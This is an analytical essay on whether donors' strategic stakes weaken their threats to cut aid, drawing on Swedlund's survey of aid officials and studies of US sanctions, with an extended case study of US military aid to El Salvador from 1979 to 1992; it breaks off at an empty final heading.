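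She was arguing against a body of work, including a 2013 article by Nielsen, that treats geopolitical motives as the main reason donors fail to enforce political conditions. She observed that strategically important countries do lose aid. Britain had considerable interests in both Pakistan and Afghanistan when it withheld aid from them. It suspended £20 million to Pakistan in November 2007, after the government there declared a state of emergency. Three years later it delayed £85 million for Afghanistan because of worries about how the money was being managed.

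Uganda is Swedlund's most telling case, because it was a key Western ally against terrorism throughout, yet donors reacted very differently to different offences. In 2012, $11 million of donors' money was found to have been stolen from an account at the prime minister's office. The Ugandan government had discovered and reported the theft itself, but donors still suspended more than $300 million. When Uganda passed a law punishing some homosexual acts, which caused an outcry around the world, they suspended a little over $100 million. Swedlund argues that donors reacted more strongly to the theft because it made their aid agencies look foolish. Ireland, one of the donors, was in a financial crisis of its own, and its newspapers were full of stories about the missing money.

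To see how general this was, Swedlund surveyed heads of cooperation, the officials who run an agency's programme in a country. Between March 2013 and July 2014, 114 of them responded, a rate of 53 per cent. They worked for 23 agencies in 20 countries in sub-Saharan Africa. She asked how likely their agency was to suspend aid after various events in their host country, and focused on those who answered "very likely".

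| Event | Share answering "very likely" |
|---|---|
| Corruption in a project the agency supports | 53% |
| Highly fraudulent election | 38% |
| Corruption in the government at large | 36% |
| Decline in respect for civil liberties | 17% |
| Moderately fraudulent election | 2% |
| Worse climate for investment | 1% |

A change of priorities at headquarters scored about the same as a decline in civil liberties. The drop from 38 to 2 per cent between the two kinds of election also matters because somebody has to decide how fraudulent an election was, and Swedlund noted that an agency that wants to keep paying has a motive to play the fraud down. A donor can also avoid deciding whether to punish an offence by not finding out about it. Swedlund mentions that the head of Norway's aid programme in Tanzania in the 1970s reportedly discouraged staff from disclosing problems with the government's policy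 of forcing people into villages. It took years for the full extent of the removals to become widely known.

Officials might be reluctant to admit that their agency tolerates abuses, since the admission would weaken its bargaining position. Swedlund therefore added a list experiment, which lets people reveal something without admitting it directly. All the officials read four harmless statements and reported how many were true, without saying which. Half the officials, chosen at random, also read a fifth statement, which said that the agency would not suspend aid over political repression, including suspected assassinations of opposition leaders, as long as the government cooperated on the agency's main priorities. Apart from chance, any difference between the two groups' average counts must come from the fifth statement.

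She estimated from this difference that 45 per cent of the officials believed their agency would keep paying. The margin of error is very wide, from 18 to 73 per cent.

The estimate was about 94 per cent for agencies that gave no budget support, which is money paid straight into the recipient's treasury, and 20 per cent for agencies that did. Swedlund argued that once a donor funds the government as a whole, anything the government does reflects on the donor. This agrees with Nielsen and others, who found donors readier to attach governance conditions to aid that goes directly to the government. It is harder to reconcile with *Aid Is Not Oil*, in which freely usable money is what important dictators manage to extract. Both may be right about different recipients. Donors may give budget support to governments they trust and withdraw it when disappointed, but keep funding a few governments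 that are too useful to cut off, whatever they do.

The agency's design also seemed to matter. An estimated 71 per cent of officials in multilateral agencies such as the World Bank, where a board of member states has to approve a suspension, expected aid to continue. The share was 46 per cent in national agencies without their own development minister and 8 per cent in those with one. A suspension is easier to impose when fewer people can block it. These figures must be very rough because each group had so few officials, but the differences are large, and answers to the direct questions about civil liberties differed in the same direction.

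British records provide a check on officials' predictions. Britain's aid department, which had its own minister, reported 39 suspensions of aid from 2006 to 2014. Only 10 concerned human rights or political governance, while the other 29 concerned corruption or poor financial management. An agency like this can believably threaten to suspend aid over misuse of its money, but its threats over political prisoners are much weaker.

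Pakistan and Afghanistan show that a large stake doesn't rule out every cut. But Britain held back only limited sums for a time, and this probably added little to the risk of losing either government as an ally. In Uganda, Ireland had to worry about newspapers and had no leading part in the region's fight against terrorism. If a superpower had stopped all its aid to an ally in the middle of a war, that would be stronger evidence against the idea that a large stake weakens threats. Swedlund also compares kinds of offence and kinds of agency rather than more and less important recipients, so the comparisons don't show how much a recipient's importance matters when the offence and the agency are the same.

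She does show, at least for development aid in Africa, that the donor's stake cannot explain everything. Uganda's value as an ally can hardly have changed much with each scandal, but the harm to the agency from being seen to do nothing did vary.

### Can more aid make a threat stronger?

*Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American sanctions, challenges the central claim more directly. It argues that aid makes threats more credible, because cutting it is one of the ways a government can hurt another with the least harm to itself. Firms that lose business to trade sanctions lobby against them, as American business groups did with the sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea. An aid cut offends few voters and saves money that the government can spend on any domestic groups that lose out. The recipient has to replace the aid quickly, and one estimate cited in the study puts the economic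 loss from such a shock at up to nearly 2 per cent of national income.

The study follows 192 politically motivated American threats between 1960 and 2010. In each year a threat could stay open, succeed, lead to sanctions or end with Washington backing down. The more development aid a country received, the more likely it was to give in rather than let the threat drag on, and the more likely Washington was to impose sanctions if it didn't. Both relationships were stronger among threats that publicly mentioned aid. When Washington imposed sanctions, they included a cut in aid in 80 of 103 cases.

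This is evidence that aid gives a donor something to threaten with. It is less clear whether the study contradicts the claim about the donor's stake, because the two arguments compare different things. Cutting aid may well hurt the donor less than stopping trade would, but a donor that has threatened only its aid is choosing between cutting the aid and continuing it, and cutting may still hurt it more. The study also leaves out military aid, where donors probably fear losing an ally most. It measures aid in dollars, on the assumption that losing $100 million is a problem for any government, so it can't distinguish a country that depends on the money from one that just receives a lot of it.

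Its own results also hint at the opposite effect. When a country received more aid, Washington was also more likely to back down than to leave the threat open. So aid seems to have made threats less likely to stay open, whatever the outcome, and the estimates don't establish that it mainly helped the side making the threat. A defence pact with the United States, which is a better sign of a strategic stake than the size of the aid budget, made Washington significantly more likely to back down but had no clear effect on the chance of success or of sanctions. This is roughly what we would expect if allies were hard to threaten, although a pact is still an imperfect measure, since the United States has had vital interests in countries it had no treaty with.

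Aid can therefore work in either direction, as dependence did in the game. The recipient's fear of losing the money could easily outweigh the donor's fear of losing the recipient in a country such as Malawi, which moved towards democracy after donors cut a quarter of their aid in the early 1990s. The recipient's fear may not outweigh the donor's when the recipient is a wartime ally.

### The threats that leave no trace

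All of this evidence has a gap. Believed threats seldom end in a cutoff, as Schelling's remark implied, and donors seldom make hopeless threats. The cutoffs that researchers can count therefore come from the remaining cases, in which a donor thought a threat worth making and the recipient refused anyway.

An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a donor has 100 disputes with unimportant recipients and 100 with important ones. It threatens all the unimportant recipients, and they believe the threat. Eighty reform, and the 20 whose leaders could not survive the reform refuse and lose their aid. The donor knows that most of the important recipients would dismiss a threat, so it threatens only the 10 it happens to be ready to break with. Five of these reform, and five refuse and lose their aid.

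A researcher who looked only at the threats that recipients defied could miss the effect of the donor's stake. The donor carried out every one of those threats, against important and unimportant recipients alike, but it got 80 reforms from one group and 5 from the other.

The error can also go in the opposite direction. Recipients are most likely to defy a threat when they have good grounds to think it is a bluff, so bluffs will be more common among defied threats than among threats in general. If a researcher finds that donors seldom follow through after a refusal, the reason may only be that recipients are good at recognizing bluffs.

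Of the 192 American threats in *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, 50 succeeded before Washington imposed sanctions, 101 led to sanctions (the article elsewhere says 103), and Washington dropped 34. A list of sanctions alone would miss those 50 successes. The study includes them because it follows each threat from its beginning, which also lets it separate the 34 dropped threats from the sanctions. It can't account for threats that Washington never made. If officials threatened their closest allies only when they were unusually determined, threats against allies would look more credible in the data than they would be in a typical dispute.

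The other designs address different parts of the problem. Swedlund asked officials about the same imaginary events in every country, so her results don't depend on which governments had actually misbehaved or been warned. But the officials' answers were predictions. Carter and Stone could observe every important vote, including those of countries that complied, and their model estimates the recipient's choice together with the US response. They argue that, without pressure over aid, democracies would oppose the United States more than autocracies do. Democracies actually oppose it less than moderately autocratic governments do, because the threat to their aid is more believable. A simple count of punishments would not have shown this effect.

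Even so, a donor has already decided whom to help before any of these studies begins, and it may have chosen governments it expected to need. Private warnings are even harder to account for, and a donor may well prefer them when it doesn't want to humiliate an ally. Researchers have to go through the records of a particular relationship to find threats that officials considered and dropped, or made in a closed meeting.

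## US military aid to El Salvador, 1979–1992

Enough American records on El Salvador are public to trace some of these private threats. The United States paid for much of the Salvadoran government's war against left-wing guerrillas, repeatedly demanded that the government's security forces stop murdering civilians, and several times threatened to end the aid. In *El Salvador* (1991), GAO, Congress's auditing agency, counted about $1.02 billion in military aid from 1980 to 1990 (about $93 million a year) and roughly $3 billion in economic aid (about $270 million a year), in the dollars of the time. Almost half of the economic aid was cash to support the country's balance of payments. El Salvador had about as many people as metropolitan Washington, yet according to Hamilton, in *El Salvador in the 1980s*, only Israel and Egypt received more American aid for a few years.

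### The 1979 coup and the fear of a second Nicaragua

Army officers had run El Salvador for decades in alliance with its landowners. Before 1980, 2 per cent of the population controlled 60 per cent of the land. President Jimmy Carter's administration halted military aid in 1977, but its efforts to make General Carlos Humberto Romero's government less repressive achieved little. In July 1979, the left-wing Sandinistas took power in nearby Nicaragua. Ladwig told Good Authority that by the end of that year El Salvador looked certain to have the next revolution.

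Junior officers overthrew Romero in October 1979 and set up a junta of soldiers and civilians that promised reform. Carter welcomed the coup. But another faction soon took control of the army from the reformers, and the first junta collapsed. According to *El Salvador*, a research brief for Congress (Storrs 1983), the army made a pact with the Christian Democratic Party early in 1980, and the resulting government began to redistribute land and reform the banks. Carter restored military aid to strengthen that government.

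Meanwhile the killing got much worse. Soldiers and policemen, often off duty and working for landowners who were losing their estates, joined death squads that murdered hundreds of people a week. Many moderate politicians resigned because the junta could not control its own forces. They formed an opposition front, the FDR, which allied with the guerrillas of the Farabundo Martí National Liberation Front (FMLN).

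Carter wanted the Salvadoran government to carry out its reforms and restrain the security forces. But according to the reference series Country Studies, his policy was flexible enough to let aid rise even as abuses rose, as long as the government seemed to be making a good-faith effort.

On 27 November 1980, kidnappers tortured and murdered six FDR leaders. The US ambassador, Robert White, recommended suspending aid. Carter had just lost the presidential election to Ronald Reagan. The Secretary of State's Panel on El Salvador, a 1993 inquiry by two retired ambassadors, thought the killers had presumably calculated, correctly, that the outgoing administration could do little about the murders. Another crime took place before the administration had time to act on White's recommendation.

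### Six weeks without military aid

On 2 December 1980, Salvadoran national guardsmen murdered four American churchwomen. President Carter responded by suspending all economic and military aid, a step he had not taken over the deaths of thousands of Salvadorans. Country Studies observes that the murders of particular Americans affected relations between the United States and El Salvador more than the general level of violence did.

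Economic aid resumed within 12 days, after the army and the Christian Democrats agreed on a new junta with the civilian José Napoleón Duarte as president. The army also promised to punish those responsible for the violence. In *Memorandum From Robert Pastor of the National Security Council Staff* (1980), Pastor told Carter's national security adviser that these promises were important and called for some positive response, but that Washington should not restore all of the aid until the army acted on them. He described a "major struggle" to make the army purge several leading officers, and wanted to begin with the transfer of two of them, Carranza and Morán. He also expected the Defense Department to have serious objections to the State Department's instructions.

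On 18 December, American officials gave Duarte three conditions for more military aid:

- the army had to transfer officers implicated in abuses,
- the security forces had to commit less violence, and
- the inquiry into the churchwomen's murders had to make rapid progress.

Even then the suspension was incomplete, because the instructions let equipment already on its way, mainly trucks, keep arriving. On 2 January Carter let some military training go ahead. The next day gunmen in a San Salvador hotel killed two American land reform advisers and the head of the Salvadoran land reform programme.

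A week later the FMLN launched what it called its final offensive. The army contained it but used up a lot of supplies and lost its last transport helicopter. In *Memorandum From Secretary of State Muskie to President Carter*, Edmund Muskie advised Carter on whether the Salvadorans had done enough to receive aid. He called progress on the three conditions mixed. The murder inquiry had been reasonably professional, he wrote, though it had stalled for two weeks over the holidays. He gave no details on whether the officers had gone or the violence had fallen.

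He was much more specific about what Washington had at stake, describing El Salvador as the key to its strategy for all of Central America. A victory for Duarte's government, he argued, would protect Honduras, encourage Guatemala's rulers to curb violence and hold open elections, and make the Sandinistas reconsider the course of their revolution.

Muskie set out four options, from sending only non-lethal equipment and training to delivering six helicopters, arms and ammunition. He recommended a middle course that included two of the six helicopters. Holding back the other four would "retain some leverage on the investigation" and leave the incoming administration with an aid programme already under way. Carter agreed. Archbishop John Roach's *Statement on Renewal of Military Aid to El Salvador* (1981) dated the public announcement to 14 January, about six weeks after the murders, and restated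 the American bishops' opposition to any military aid.

The government was in danger, but Muskie noted that it had fought successfully with relatively little non-lethal help from the United States, and that it could get arms and ammunition elsewhere, though it would have trouble paying for them. He did not claim that it would fall without American weapons, and he warned that many Democrats in Congress would strongly oppose sending any. The State Department still announced $5 million in equipment and services soon afterwards. The package included arms and ammunition, the first lethal aid since 1977. By March, according to Unfinished Sentences' *Remembering Río Lempa*, the Salvadoran army was using newly arrived American helicopters in a series of operations around the country, and that month it also carried out mass killings at the Río Lempa.

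The United States carried out its threat to withhold aid in December 1980, but it dropped most of its conditions when the rebels attacked, before any court had tried anyone for the murders. The Salvadoran army had learned that the United States could suspend aid over the killing of Americans and then resume it in response to a rebel offensive.

### Reagan's turn to inducement

Time's *How a Policy Was Born* reports that two of Reagan's advisers told him in December 1980, before he took office, that El Salvador would probably be his first testing ground. His administration soon published its evidence of a communist plan to arm the rebels. The text, preserved in a United Nations document, alleged that communist states had promised nearly 800 tons of weapons and equipment and secretly delivered nearly 200. The new secretary of state, Alexander Haig, announced that international terrorism would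 replace human rights as an American concern. Statements like these showed the Salvadoran army how much Washington thought it had at stake in El Salvador.

According to Ladwig, the administration still wanted reform because it saw reform as part of defeating the insurgency. But it believed in persuading allies rather than berating them in public or withholding their aid. It increased both kinds of aid and sent about 50 military advisers. In early 1982, after the rebels attacked the Ilopango air base and other targets, it provided another $55 million in emergency military aid.

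At American urging, El Salvador held elections in March 1982 for an assembly to write a new constitution. Nearly 1.5 million people voted, although rebels tried to disrupt the elections. Some credit for this can fairly go to inducement. But elections threatened the army less than prosecutions did, and a coalition of right-wing parties won 60 per cent of the vote. The assembly chose Álvaro Magaña, a centrist with the army's support, as interim president.

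### The certifications

Congress was less patient. A law of 1981 made military aid depend on certification, a formal statement by the president to Congress, every six months, that El Salvador met the legal conditions. Under section 728 of the International Security and Development Cooperation Act, the president had to certify that the Salvadoran government

- was making a "concerted and significant effort" to respect internationally recognised human rights,
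- was "achieving substantial control" over its armed forces,
- was making "continued progress" on economic and political reforms, including land reform,
- was committed to free elections, and
- had made good-faith efforts to investigate the murders of the churchwomen and the land reform advisers.

The threat was to stop military aid unless the president issued a certification, but he was the person who most wanted the aid to continue. An early draft of the bill would have let Congress overrule him. A committee removed that provision because it had too little support and Reagan threatened to veto any bill that contained it.

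Reagan signed the first certification on 28 January 1982. The day before, newspapers had reported a massacre in and around the village of El Mozote, where the American-trained Atlacatl Battalion had killed more than 500 men, women and children the previous month. The embassy sent two officers to investigate, but they never reached the village because the rebels held it. Assistant Secretary of State Thomas Enders told Congress there was no evidence to confirm a massacre, but exhumations confirmed it ten years later.

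George Shultz, who replaced Haig, signed the later certifications, at least once after long discussions about whether he should. Enders had told Congress that the law required progress, not an end to the abuses, so almost any improvement would satisfy it. One congressman who opposed the policy told the Secretary of State's Panel that he and his colleagues could not defeat the administration outright, so they devised the requirement, knowing that the administration "would certify, no matter what". The Panel thought the process may have given Washington some useful leverage at first. It then became mechanical, because everyone could see that the administration would not end the aid.

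The embassy was meanwhile trying to make its own threats. In October 1982 Ambassador Deane Hinton told businessmen in San Salvador that as many as 30,000 of their countrymen had been murdered, and insisted that the country clean up its death squads. White House aides complained to reporters that he had gone public. When the State Department printed the speech, it changed "murdered" to "killed illegally". Both responses gave the Salvadoran army reason to doubt that Washington backed the ambassador.

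Congress had one method that didn't depend on the president's judgement of Salvadoran conduct, which was to appropriate less than he asked for. Storrs recorded these decisions on military aid during 1983:

| Money at issue | Reagan's request | What Congress allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 1983, moved from other programmes | $60 million | $30 million |
| Fiscal 1983, supplementary | $50 million | $25 million |
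| Fiscal 1984 | $86.3 million | up to $64.8 million |

These cuts were real, but they depended only loosely on what the Salvadorans did. Aid was also still growing, so the cuts only slowed its growth.

The debate in Washington that year was partly about whether threats to cut off aid were credible. Storrs reported that those who wanted to end military aid thought American pressure had failed because powerful Salvadorans were convinced the United States would never stop paying. Their opponents said that a cutoff would bring a guerrilla victory, or would first weaken the moderates around Magaña so badly that right-wing officers would overthrow them and then lose the war. They also pointed out that Hinton's speech had strengthened some Salvadorans' view that the country should reject American aid if it came with so much interference. Storrs's brief does not suggest that any other patron was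 ready to replace the United States.

In November 1983 Congress passed a bill to continue the certifications for another year. Reagan blocked it on 30 November by not signing it. Shultz then said it would have been "very difficult" to certify El Salvador in January.

### Bush's ultimatum, December 1983

The war was going badly for the Salvadoran government by then. Time's *Death threats, army setbacks* reported that about 7,000 rebels had attacked more than 60 towns in two months. The American-trained army of 25,000 was on the defensive, and a military observer described its morale as shot. If a high stake weakens a donor's threats, this was a poor time for the United States to threaten to withhold aid.

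The death squads were also reviving at this time. On 25 November the new ambassador, Thomas Pickering, publicly accused the Salvadoran authorities of failing to act against killers whom the security forces knew well. He warned that economic and military aid would depend on evidence that the government was dealing with them. Fred Iklé, a senior Pentagon official, said during a visit that the death squads served the communist cause, but the Washington Post reported that he was also urging more military aid to revive the army's war effort. Together with Reagan's veto five days after Pickering's speech, this gave the Salvadorans a good deal of evidence that the warnings weren't serious.

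In December Vice President George H. W. Bush travelled to El Salvador on what Ladwig called a secret mission. He met the country's officials and top commanders and told them to stop the death squads. According to the Secretary of State's Panel, he said that if they didn't, he and Reagan would "lead the charge" to end the aid. His party also handed over a list of leading military figures who had to leave their commands for the aid to continue. The panel's account of the meeting mentions no deadline.

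Bush's threat was fairly easy to carry out. Congress had already shown that it would cut the administration's requests, and the aid had survived at its existing level because the White House kept fighting for it. Reagan and Bush mainly had to stop defending it. The threat also carried more weight coming from Bush. When a Democratic congressman said that aid should stop, Salvadoran officers could count on the White House to resist him, but after this meeting they had less reason to expect that.

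The demand for transfers was also easy to check, because an officer either kept his command or lost it, whereas a government could always claim to be making progress against death squads. NZPA-Reuter's *El Salvador plans to exile more death squad officers* reported that Magaña told an American magazine in January 1984 that he planned to exile three officers that week for their links to the squads. Human rights groups told GAO that death squad killings decreased after the visit. The Secretary of State's Panel, which was generally sympathetic to the diplomats, called the visit the most dramatically successful American effort to pressure the Salvadorans.

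In a 1984 memorandum, CIA analysts wrote that the Salvadoran government's and army's efforts against the death squads had "made little progress" and were aimed almost exclusively at placating Washington. The National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, received a heavily censored copy in 1987 that gave the impression that the Salvadorans were taking effective steps. It obtained the fuller version quoted here in 1993.

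The two accounts can both be true. Bush got much of the change he could observe. Officers who feared losing the aid could have produced it by telling the squads to kill fewer people and sending a few notorious colleagues abroad, while leaving the organisations intact and prosecuting nobody. That would have saved lives but also allowed the killing to resume once Washington eased its pressure.

In 1984 a bipartisan commission on Central America recommended countering the foreign-supported forces in the region and promoting democracy and economic growth there. GAO reports that Congress responded by increasing military aid to El Salvador rather than cutting it.

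### A verdict in the churchwomen's case

A second threat was in force at the same time. On 14 November 1983, a few weeks before Bush's trip, Reagan signed a spending law, Public Law 98-151, that withheld 30 per cent of the $64.8 million in military aid for fiscal 1984, or about $19.4 million, until the accused in the churchwomen's case were brought to trial, according to Storrs, or until the court reached a verdict, according to GAO. The law withheld a further 10 per cent until the president certified continued progress on land reform.

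The case had stalled in the courts for three years. An embassy officer had solved it in 1981 with information from a sensitive source, despite what the panel called foot-dragging and a cover-up. But the Salvadoran judges were frightened, and an appeals court ordered another investigation before a judge sent five guardsmen to trial in October 1983. In May 1984 a court convicted all five and sentenced them to 30 years in prison. It was one of the first convictions of Salvadoran security personnel for murdering Americans.

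The law probably helped. It named one case, fixed the sum, and did not let the president decide that a good-faith effort was enough. But a judge had already ordered the trial before Reagan signed the law, after years of pressure from the embassy and threats from Congress, and Bush had made his own threat in between, so it is hard to say how much the $19.4 million contributed. The condition also required relatively little. The five men were low-ranking, and a court could meet the condition without acting against the higher officers who the women's families believed had been involved.

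### Duarte and the slackening of conditions

Duarte won the presidential election of 1984, giving Washington a Salvadoran leader it admired. In Ladwig's account, neither the White House nor Congress felt much need to keep pressing him, and they dropped most of the conditions on aid. Shultz instructed his ambassador to provide a high level of support against the guerrillas and to help build democratic institutions and respect for human rights. Duarte was central to this policy, so threatening to withhold aid from his government would have put the policy at risk.

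Duarte's incomplete control of the army also weakened pressure on him. In *Article Review 69*, a review of Ladwig's research, Ucko (2017) points out that the armed forces under Duarte acted independently and often resisted the government's wishes. Cutting aid might therefore have punished the president for the conduct of officers who already disliked him.

Washington also learned less about what was happening in El Salvador. Ambassador Edwin Corr, who worked closely with Duarte, sent fewer reports, and the State Department's inspector general criticised the embassy for leaving bad news, particularly about corruption, out of its cables. Corr delivered bad news by telephone or in person instead.

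Under the one condition that survived from 1985 onwards, Congress withheld $5 million in military aid each year until El Salvador had "pursued all legal avenues" in the murders of the two land reform advisers. A court convicted the two gunmen, both guardsmen, five years after the crime, but dismissed the charges against the officers accused of planning it. An amnesty freed the gunmen in 1987. The $5 million was about a twentieth of the average annual military aid, and the Salvadoran army evidently preferred losing it to putting its officers in prison.

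Washington was more willing to insist on changes to economic policy. In 1984, USAID pressed for unpopular austerity measures, and the Salvadoran government adopted them because it felt it had little choice. Thousands protested in the streets. Ucko notes that the economy grew by only 1 per cent between 1984 and 1989, and he doubts that the measures suited a fragile country at war.

Ladwig says that reform stopped in these years and political violence began to return. The violence was still far below its 1980 level. State Department figures show that civilian deaths from political violence fell from more than 700 a month in 1980 to about 17 a month in 1989, and the independent monitoring group Americas Watch also found a large decline.

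In September 1988, soldiers near San Sebastián murdered ten detainees and claimed that the victims had died in an ambush. They obstructed Duarte's inquiries for months. In February 1989, Vice President Dan Quayle visited and told the Salvadorans that the case put American aid at risk. The army then agreed to a genuine investigation, asked the FBI for help, and within about five weeks handed nine men to the civilian courts. A year later the courts had released all of them except the major in charge, who had still not stood trial in 1993. The aid continued, though Congress added the case to its conditions for the yearly $5 million.

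Quayle's threat brought arrests quickly because the army could order them. Punishment would have taken years of pressure on the courts, which a vice president could not apply in a visit.

### The Jesuit murders and the halving of military aid

On 11 November 1989 the FMLN attacked San Salvador in its largest urban offensive of the war. Five days later soldiers of the Atlacatl Battalion murdered six Jesuit priests, their housekeeper and her daughter at the Central American University. A rebel offensive in January 1981 had led Washington to restore aid, but this time Washington saw its stake differently. *Small is Beautiful* (Ucko 2014) explains that the Cold War was ending and the new Bush administration was more interested in negotiating a way out than in defeating the FMLN.

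At first the administration did not turn against the army, and Human Rights Watch accused it of shielding the soldiers from blame. An eyewitness, Lucía Barrera de Cerna, had seen men in what looked like army uniforms. An embassy officer accompanied her to the United States, ostensibly for her protection. American officials interrogated her there, and she changed her story under intense FBI questioning.

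Evidence against the army soon came out anyway. In January 1990 the Salvadoran authorities arrested eight soldiers, including a colonel, while a ninth had already deserted. The case then slowed down, and in August the State Department refused to approve $19.6 million in new orders for military equipment. This was a substantial part of the roughly $54 million in military aid that El Salvador had not yet spent that month, according to GAO's *El Salvador* (1990). The country also had $378 million in unspent economic aid, which Washington did not freeze because it wanted to put pressure on the officers without bankrupting the government.

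Congress went further that autumn. It appropriated $85 million in military aid for fiscal 1991 and withheld half of it, $42.5 million. The terms covered the conduct of both sides in the war:

- The president could release the withheld half if he reported that the FMLN was refusing to take part in peace efforts, threatening the government's survival with its attacks, still acquiring weapons from abroad, or committing violence against civilians.
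- All of the aid would stop if he reported that the government was not actively seeking peace, or had failed to investigate and prosecute the Jesuit murders thoroughly.

Under the 1981 law, Reagan had been able to keep all of the aid flowing by certifying that the Salvadoran government was making progress on human rights. The 1990 law withheld half the aid and made its release depend on what the FMLN rebels did, so certification was no longer enough, and the army would lose money even if Bush did nothing. The law also gave the FMLN a reason to restrain itself, since an atrocity or a new offensive by the rebels could restore the army's funds.

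The Salvadoran army needed American aid. In February 1989 the American commander for the region testified that less than $90 million a year would keep operations going but would not replace lost and worn-out equipment. By January 1991 only 11 of the army's attack helicopters were flying, and an American officer expected none to be flying within six months. The administration arranged to send six more of the same model, so even while cutting aid, it was protecting the army's main advantage.

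In December 1990 a judge ordered the accused soldiers to stand trial. By then the State Department had released the frozen $19.6 million, citing an increase in FMLN violence since late November. In January 1991 the rebels shot down an American helicopter, and two servicemen aboard were killed after it came down. The same month Bush authorised the release of the $42.5 million, on the grounds that the FMLN was attacking civilian targets and receiving lethal aid from Nicaragua. But he suspended its use until mid-March, unless an urgent need arose, to encourage the rebels to accept a UN-supervised ceasefire.

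Ucko says that the restored aid emboldened the army to crack down on the rebels so hard that it endangered the peace talks. But GAO found that none of the $42.5 million had become available by 1 April, so if the army did become bolder before then, the cause was probably the announcement or other aid. Either way, the decision sent a mixed message, because Bush was authorising more money in response to what the rebels had done while the army was still failing to do what Congress had asked. Two prosecutors in the Jesuit case had resigned that January, accusing the army and the attorney general of interfering, and the State Department itself considered the army's cooperation unsatisfactory.

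The case did move forward. On 22 February 1991 the high command asked the Ministry of Justice to expand its investigation of the army's role. The trial finally took place in September, and Colonel Guillermo Benavides and a lieutenant were later sentenced to 30 years in prison. Several others received lighter sentences or went free. A UN truth commission later accused the chief of staff, René Emilio Ponce, and other senior officers of ordering the murders. Ponce remained in the army until June 1993.

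The government and the FMLN signed a peace agreement in January 1992, partly because of the pressure on military aid. Ucko also credits the loss of Soviet support for the rebels, a business class that no longer depended on the army to control farm workers, and two years of mediation in which the United Nations played a large part. The FMLN disarmed and became a political party. GAO's *Aid to El Salvador* (1992) records that the United States pledged $20 million over two years to help establish a new civilian police force.

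## What El Salvador shows about stake and leverage

The argument that Washington's own stake in El Salvador weakened its threats comes mainly from Benjamin Schwarz, a RAND Corporation analyst who spent two years assessing the policy for the Defense Department. RAND published his report, *American counterinsurgency doctrine and El Salvador*, in 1991, and that October Schwarz (1991) summarized his argument in a newspaper article, *A Forced March to Peace*. He wrote that Salvadoran officers and landowners welcomed American money but ignored American advice because the reforms would have taken away their privileges. They could ignore it because Republicans and Democrats were equally determined that the country should not fall to the FMLN. Schwarz asked how anybody could press the army by threatening to end aid when Washington kept affirming that it would "draw a line" against communism there.

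In a later essay, *Dirty Hands*, Schwarz (1998) criticized the congressional Democrats for attaching conditions to the aid but being unwilling to accept the consequences of enforcing them. He quoted Stephen Solarz, a liberal congressman who wanted neither a guerrilla victory nor aid to a government whose forces abducted and tortured people. Solarz hadn't said which he would choose, but the Salvadorans could guess that he would continue the aid rather than let the guerrillas win. Only a few members of Congress, such as Gerry Studds, would have stopped the aid even though they expected the FMLN to win as a result.

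The commission on Central America led by the former secretary of state Henry Kissinger had the same difficulty. Its January 1984 report recommended that any increase in military aid depend on progress towards free elections, a working judicial system and an end to the death squads. Kissinger and two other members added a note to the report saying, in effect, that the United States could not let human rights abuses stand in the way of supporting a government so important to its security. A Salvadoran officer who read the note would have had a reason to disregard the condition.

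As evidence, Schwarz noted that the army removed some notorious officers from command and let a land reform begin, but gutted changes that threatened its position. By 1989 the courts had not convicted any officers, although the army and the death squads had committed perhaps 40,000 political murders and the United States had spent $15 million to help the justice system. In a study that Massing (1989) quoted in *The Stale, Small War in El Salvador*, four US Army lieutenant colonels similarly called the Salvadoran military "remarkably immune" to American attempts to reform it.

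This evidence shows that pressure often failed, but not that the Salvadorans thought Washington was bluffing, because an army may refuse a demand even when it expects to lose the money. One way to tell disbelief from defiance is to check whether the aid continued after a refusal. Under the certification law, the army changed little and the aid kept coming, as Schwarz's argument predicts. But when Congress withheld $5 million a year over the land reform murders, the threat was credible and the army still gave up the money. Schwarz's evidence includes both kinds of failure, so the American stake probably explains fewer of them than he supposed.

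Fair (2019) offers some indirect support for his view of what the Salvadorans believed. In a review of Ladwig's book *The forgotten front*, she noted that client governments seem to be most stubborn when they depend completely on American aid. She thought this was probably because American behaviour encourages them to believe they are too important to fail.

### Ladwig's sixteen episodes

Ladwig thought that the United States could press such a government if it attached conditions to its aid and intended to enforce them. He identified sixteen episodes in the war in which Washington tried to influence Salvadoran policy, and coded each by the method Washington used. Byers (2018) explains in *The Forgotten Front (Book Review)* that an event qualifies for Ladwig's study if the client government initially opposed a change and the United States then tried to persuade it. The event counts as conditionality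 if the client had to make the change before it got the aid, and as inducement if the aid came first. According to Ucko, three of the sixteen Salvadoran episodes were inducement, which leaves thirteen for conditionality.

Ucko reports that conditional aid was consistently more effective than unconditional aid, which often brought only limited or short-lived cooperation, at least on sensitive matters. Byers reports that across the book's 26 such events, in three wars, clients almost always complied when Washington set conditions and never did when it relied on inducement alone.

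This compares two methods, but testing the claim about the donor's stake requires comparing large stakes with small ones, and Ladwig has hardly any small ones. Fair notes that Washington regarded all three countries in the book as strategically important, and that Ladwig chose them partly for that reason. He can therefore show that a large stake doesn't make conditions useless, which is enough to refute the strongest version of Schwarz's argument, but not whether the same conditions would have achieved more, or achieved it sooner, if Washington had cared less about the outcome.

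It is also unclear which threats belong in the conditionality group. Ladwig told Good Authority that Reagan's policy before late 1983 was inducement, even though the law had made military aid depend on certification since January 1982. That description is sensible, because the administration made sure the aid continued. But if he coded the episodes in the same way, a condition that nobody meant to enforce would count as inducement. The conditionality group would then consist largely of threats that Washington was ready to carry out, and their success would be less surprising. Measuring how often a donor with a large stake makes hollow threats would require sorting the episodes by what Washington announced, then counting how many of the announced conditions it was prepared to enforce.

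Ucko also had objections, the first of which concerned the three cases of inducement. If inducement works one time in three, three attempts would all fail about 30 per cent of the time (2/3 × 2/3 × 2/3), so three failures in El Salvador would be weak evidence against it. The failures in Vietnam add some evidence, although they come from a different war and a different client.

He also doubted that the episodes were independent, because each threat affected what the Salvadorans expected of the next one. When Carter restored military aid in January 1981 with his conditions mostly unmet, he made every later warning a little harder to believe. An episode could also make later threats more believable. If Bush's visit caused several later demands to succeed, those successes are closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

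Neither government was a single actor. Duarte could not make the army obey him, and the White House resisted conditions that Congress imposed. By the last years of the war, Washington was using aid to send messages to the Salvadoran government, its army and the FMLN guerrillas at the same time, and Ucko wondered whom it had punished and whom it had rewarded. The game of aid and refusal overlooks these divisions, because it assumes that whoever would lose the aid would also have to reform.

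Ucko still did not reject the finding. He expected that a larger set of cases would have produced the same result, and he thought it rather obvious that conditions were superior.

### Reform or force

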